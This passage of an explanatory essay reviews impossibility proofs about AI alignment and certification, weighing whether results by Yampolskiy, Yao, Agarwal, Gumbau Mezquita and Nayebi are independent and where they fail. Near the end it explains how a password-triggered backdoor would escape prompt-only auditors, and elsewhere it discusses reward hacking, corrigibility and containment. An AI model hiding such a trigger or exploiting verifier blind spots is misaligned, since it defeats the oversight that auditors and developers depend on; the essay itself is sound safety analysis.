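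The proofs differ more on what abstention achieves. In most of these settings, "I don't know" is not an error, but Xu and colleagues' formal definition usually counts it as one. In the early version of Karpowicz's proof, a model that abstains completely is truthful but fails to use its knowledge.

None of these theorems specifies how often a useful model should abstain. OpenAI points out that deciding when to abstain can be easier for a model with less knowledge. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one with some knowledge has to assess its confidence each time. Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading 2025 models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers.

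## Are the proofs that AI cannot be aligned or certified independent of one another?

In the proofs about hallucination, the word "hallucination" referred to several different failures. Proofs about alignment and certification rule out more similar things, so agreement among them could be stronger evidence. However, many of them follow from the same theorem, or hold only if safety means never making a mistake.

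### Several limits from one theorem

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 results and sort most of them into five categories, according to what makes the task impossible:

- **Deduction:** no program or formal system can answer every question of a certain kind. Turing's result about the halting problem belongs here.
- **Indistinguishability:** different causes produce the same data. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, so behaviour alone does not reveal a person's goals.
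- **Induction:** limited experience fits many different theories. The no-free-lunch theorems are examples.
- **Trade-offs:** nothing can meet several criteria at once, as in Arrow's theorem and the fairness results.
- **Intractability:** an answer exists but takes too long to find.

Two proofs from different categories are less likely to share a flaw than two from the same category. But the survey describes the deductive results as the most damaging for AI safety, and the vast majority of those it lists rest on Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, a general form of the diagonal argument.

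Two well-known results about AI are even more closely related. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can recognise in advance every program that would harm people, and concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence. Yampolskiy had argued in 2017 that nobody can fully verify software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe both as corollaries of Rice's theorem, so the two results should count as one proof. The containment theorem is also narrower than its name suggests. It rules out inspecting every program and letting only the harmless ones run, but not disconnecting a computer from the internet or refusing to run a program.

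The survey points out weaknesses, including some in Yampolskiy's own work. It marks his proof that AI is uncontrollable, which uses the "Disobey!" paradox, as valid only "under degenerate conditions" and notes that the same proof would rule out controlling other people or even oneself. It concludes that nobody can prove an AI system 100 per cent safe but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable".

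### Yao's five proofs

*The Alignment Trap*, by Jasper Yao, claims to give five independent proofs that machine learning cannot produce safe AI. Yet Yao writes that the theorems are "not independent arguments" but confirmations of a single paradox. According to this paradox, developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules of good behaviour, but only someone who knew all the rules could supply the examples that would make a model safe. The second claim is doubtful, because people who cannot define a cat can still label photographs of cats, and models learn to recognise cats from those labels.

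Yao states four assumptions:

- A powerful AI system can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a finite set of inputs, and the set grows with the system's capability.
- A system is safe only if no possible input makes it cause a catastrophe.
- A higher rate of error never means a lower risk.
- Society tolerates less risk as AI becomes more powerful.

The five proofs use these and other assumptions in different ways:

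| Proof | Claim | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Safe networks fill no volume in the space of possible networks | A tiny change can make any safe network unsafe |
| Computational | Checking a network's safety is intractable | The network can compute any logical formula, and one unsafe answer is too many |
| Statistical | No feasible amount of data can teach safety | Disasters are rare, and safe networks fill no volume |
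| Information-theoretic | The rules of safety do not fit in a network | The rules are mostly arbitrary |
| Dynamic | Training does not lead to a safe network | Capability and safety conflict, and safe networks fill no volume |

The computational proof depends most directly on the first two assumptions. Yao turns a logical formula into a network whose output is safe if and only if the input variables make the formula true. The network is therefore safe on every input only if the formula is always true, and checking that is intractable unless P equals NP. But if a formula with 30 variables is false for only one setting, the network errs on about one input in a billion. The proof therefore applies only to inspectors who cannot tolerate even that error rate. An inspector who only wants to rule out error rates above 1 per cent can try 300 random inputs, which would expose a network with a higher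 rate at least 95 per cent of the time.

Yao's information-theoretic proof includes a counting argument that also relies on unlimited expressiveness. If a system can compute any yes-or-no function of 10 binary digits and only one of those functions is safe, then about one function in 10³⁰⁸ is safe. Yao's example of the safe function always outputs 0. A programmer could write that function in one line, so a function can be rare among all functions and still be easy to build.

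The geometric proof matters most for the claim of independence because two other proofs rely on its conclusion. One of Yao's two statistical arguments assumes, based on the geometric proof and the counting argument, that safe networks have zero probability before training. The dynamic proof's argument that training will miss the safe networks assumes as an axiom that they form an extremely thin set. If safe networks fill some volume, all of these arguments fail together.

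Safe networks probably do fill some volume, because the geometric proof contains a mistake. In the proof, a network's margin is how far it is from behaving unsafely, and the network is safe if this margin is large enough. Suppose the required margin is 1 and a network's margin is 1.5. Yao accepts that the margin changes gradually as the network's parameters change, so all sufficiently similar networks also have margins above 1, and together they fill a small region. Yao's mistake is to argue that an arbitrarily small change could push the margin below 1, which is possible only if the margin is exactly 1.

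Yao's own experiment also fits badly with the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) met a safety threshold of 1 per cent. A random sample should almost never hit a set with no volume, yet Yao presents the figure as support for the theorem.

Another theorem in the paper extends the result to any tolerance for error. This cannot be right, since every network is safe if we tolerate an error rate of 100 per cent. The proof mistakenly treats the networks that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when it is the other way round.

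These objections do not refute Yao's remaining argument, which is statistical. A learner needs about three million independent examples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million disaster at least once. This is true of anyone who learns only from ordinary experience, and pilots avoid the problem by practising engine failures in a simulator.

### Agarwal's two barriers

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) claims only two barriers and tries to prove that they are independent. The paper considers verifiers, which are procedures that declare an AI system aligned or unaligned. A verifier is sound if it never approves an unaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

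The first barrier is computational. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple requirements is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network. If P and NP differ, no tractable verifier for these networks can be both sound and complete. Rice's theorem shows that the problem is undecidable for systems that can run any program. Agarwal notes that today's language models have fixed limits on input length and numerical precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

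The second barrier is about evidence. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold, θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Suppose θ is 0.04 in one system and 0.06 in another. Their outputs differ only for inputs between those two values. A verifier that tests only other inputs gets identical outputs from both systems, so it must give them the same verdict. If it is sound, it must reject both, including the aligned one, so it is not complete.

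Agarwal argues that the barriers are independent by removing each in turn. If P equalled NP, the computational barrier for ReLU networks would disappear, but a verifier could still try only finitely many inputs. If an oracle could always supply an input on which two systems differ, the verifier would no longer lack evidence, but deciding whether a system is aligned would still be NP-hard or undecidable.

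A better way to test whether two proofs are independent is to ask whether the limit would still exist if the basis of one proof failed, rather than to point out that they use different mathematics. The three symmetry theorems also used different methods, but nobody had asked what would happen without ordinary Lie algebras.

### What the verifier is allowed to see

Agarwal's test has a gap because the proof of the second barrier changes what the verifier can see. The definitions give the verifier the system itself, including its parameters, but the proof assumes that the verifier sees only the system's answers to its queries. If two systems give the same answers but have different parameters, a verifier that can read the parameters can judge them differently.

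In the threshold example, such a verifier reads θ and compares it with 0.05. It is sound, complete and tractable, which the theorem rules out. Even a verifier that can only send queries does well if it is given the standard. It can query the system at 0.05 and approve it if the output is 1. Its only error is to reject the system with a threshold of exactly 0.05. Agarwal avoids this in a stronger bound on how many systems a verifier must wrongly reject, by choosing the standard after the verifier's queries are fixed.

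Agarwal's experiment also shows what reading the system can achieve. It applied interval bound propagation, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, to a small trained network with two inputs. For example, if x is anywhere between 0.5 and 1, then 2x − 0.5 is between 0.5 and 1.5. One calculation covers infinitely many inputs without querying the network. The method proved that the network met a safety requirement on regions of up to 49 per cent of the target area, and gave no verdict on regions of 64 per cent or more. Agarwal presents the failure on larger regions as confirmation of the second barrier, but the method failed because its ranges had become too wide, not because it had tried too few inputs.

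So whether the two barriers are independent depends on the verifier. An outside auditor who can only send prompts faces both of Agarwal's barriers. A developer who can read the network faces only the computational one, and if P equalled NP, that barrier would also disappear for the networks and requirements that Katz and colleagues studied.

Both barriers also concern guarantees that hold for every possible input. The paper is inconsistent about whether the first barrier needs the formal version of this assumption, but its proof requires the verifier to be right about a system's behaviour on every input. Neither barrier applies if a hospital accepts a small risk and future questions resemble the test questions. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Agarwal accepts that such guarantees are possible,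 and suggests that every safety claim should state which inputs it covers and which of the three properties it gives up.

### When a system changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, but he attributes this to a single cause. In his view, a system general enough to run any program is too general for anyone to certify. He says sampling is not the cause of the difficulty.

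He considers several ways to escape Rice's theorem. One is that real computers are finite, so any one fixed system is checkable in principle. But he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can decide whether an arbitrary safety property holds on all possible finite hardware. Trakhtenbrot's proof is also a reduction from the halting problem.

A second way to try to avoid Rice's theorem is to certify a system now and let it improve itself later. Suppose an AI system never deletes a protected file, and we ask whether its next version will delete it. If what the current program computes determines what the next version will compute, then whether the next version deletes the file is a property of what the current program computes. This property is non-trivial if some programs' next versions delete the file and others' don't, so Rice's theorem applies again.

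A third approach is to have one AI system supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to judge a general system must be equally general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end.

He treats these results as one obstruction at different levels, so they are not independent support. They still show that particular ways around the obstruction fail, which is what Schupbach asks of a new result.

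However, he goes too far in claiming that no algorithm can certify a system's future safety unless the system's behaviour stops changing. Suppose a program outputs 0, and each update raises its output by one. If safety means never outputting a negative number, this program is safe forever although it never stops changing. Its safety is easy to prove, even though no general method can identify every such program.

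### The cost of reaching agreement

A limit on communication gives more independent evidence, because it doesn't depend on the halting problem or on P and NP being different. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they roughly agree about how well things are going on each of several objectives. Even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, there are cases in which they need to exchange at least about

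M × N² × log(1/ε) bits,

where M is the number of objectives, N is the number of participants and ε is the largest disagreement they can accept. With 5 objectives, 10 participants and a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to about 3,300 bits before allowing for a constant factor, or roughly a paragraph of text. The cost becomes prohibitive if M is astronomically large, for example if every possible situation needs its own objective. For one natural class of conversations, the bound also grows with the number of possible situations.

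Nayebi pairs these limits with methods that always bring the participants to agreement eventually, and concludes that alignment is "tractable in principle" if people choose a small set of objectives and exploit the structure of the task. So the theorem counts against trying to specify every human value in full, but it does not support the claim that alignment is impossible.

Part of Nayebi's argument overlaps with *The Alignment Trap*. Nayebi considers participants with limited computing power who learn each other's beliefs by sampling. If those beliefs differ only about a rare event, the number of samples they need grows in inverse proportion to the event's probability. Yao's argument about rare disasters relies on the same fact. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what people want, is unavoidable somewhere in a large enough space of situations.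 But this applies to methods that sample without knowing where to look, and Nayebi recommends concentrating tests on the most dangerous situations instead.

A companion paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), contains both an impossibility proof and a positive result about corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi proves that no single reward of the usual kind can ensure corrigibility in every environment that has an off switch, a way for the agent to tamper with its reward, and catastrophic outcomes that still earn a reward.

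Nayebi then gives the agent five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task. The goals are weighted so that a lower one can never outweigh a higher one. For example, if the agent would lose 20 points by acting without approval and could gain at most 11, its best policy is to wait. The first proof covers a one-round game in which the agent can act, wait for a person's decision or shut itself down. Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to new agents that the original agent creates. It also puts an upper limit on the chance of a violation if the agent has learned the goals imperfectly.

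The same paper proves that nobody can decide in general whether a hacked agent will ever stop being corrigible. This is consistent with the positive theorem, which covers agents built to a particular design. Checking safety over a limited number of steps is feasible, even for a hacked agent. The guarantees are also modest, since Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. Developers would still need to train a model that really has these five goals.

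### Building a program together with its proof

Rice's theorem leaves room for proofs about particular programs, so a developer can write one program and show that it meets a requirement.

Sorting is a simple example. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether it sorts all lists correctly. But we can write a program that takes numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already sorted. A list of one number is in order, and each insertion keeps the list in order, so the program correctly sorts lists of any length. Agarwal mentions proofs about sorting as an example of the certainty that alignment lacks, but those proofs also show that a finite argument can cover infinitely many inputs.

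A developer can sometimes guarantee safety without understanding the whole system. Suppose an AI agent can delete files only by sending a request to a small separate program, which rejects any request that names a protected file. If that program works, the protected files are safe whatever the agent does, even if it is undecidable whether the agent will ever try to delete one. The reduction behind the containment theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the agent can carry out the forbidden action.

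Another approach is to make the system supply the proof. In proof-carrying code, a program must come with a proof that it is safe, and a simple checker confirms each step. Checking the proof is easy even though finding it may be very hard. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the checker can be fast, but objects that it will block some safe actions whose proofs are too long or complex. This is a real drawback, but it reduces the scheme's completeness, not its safety. The scheme also weakens his claim that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises.

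### Why the limits may still matter

Defenders of the impossibility proofs can accept all of this and reply that it helps only people who choose to build checkable systems. A regulator may have to judge systems that companies submit without having designed them with a proof in mind. If those systems can be arbitrary programs, no method will judge all of them correctly. The regulator can demand a proof with each system, but will then have to reject some safe and useful ones. If other countries don't demand proofs, companies may build those systems there. Yampolskiy made a similar point about careless developers when he replied to Russell.

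Rare failures can also matter a great deal. Yao imagines an AI system that makes 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion, so it would fail about every 11.6 days. If each failure could be a catastrophe, 3,000 successful tests would offer almost no reassurance. Like Yampolskiy, who compared AI safety with cryptography, Yao expects a powerful system with the wrong goals to search for the exceptional cases.

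A hidden trigger is a concrete example of this worry. Yao describes a system that uses a secret cryptographic key to decide when to misbehave, and claims that detecting this would take exponential effort. But the system misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so a few random tests would expose it. A system that misbehaves only when given a secret password would be much harder to detect. A 128-bit password has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an auditor who can only send prompts will almost certainly never find it. Reading the system's parameters may not help if the trigger is disguised well enough.

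The defenders' case is therefore strongest for powerful systems that someone else built and that can be inspected only from outside. A company that designs its own system around a small, checkable safeguard is in a much better position, as long as it can state exactly what the safeguard must prevent. Deleting a file is easy to define, but nobody has a precise definition of manipulating a person. None of these theorems about verification shows that such a definition is impossible, since they all assume a precise requirement.
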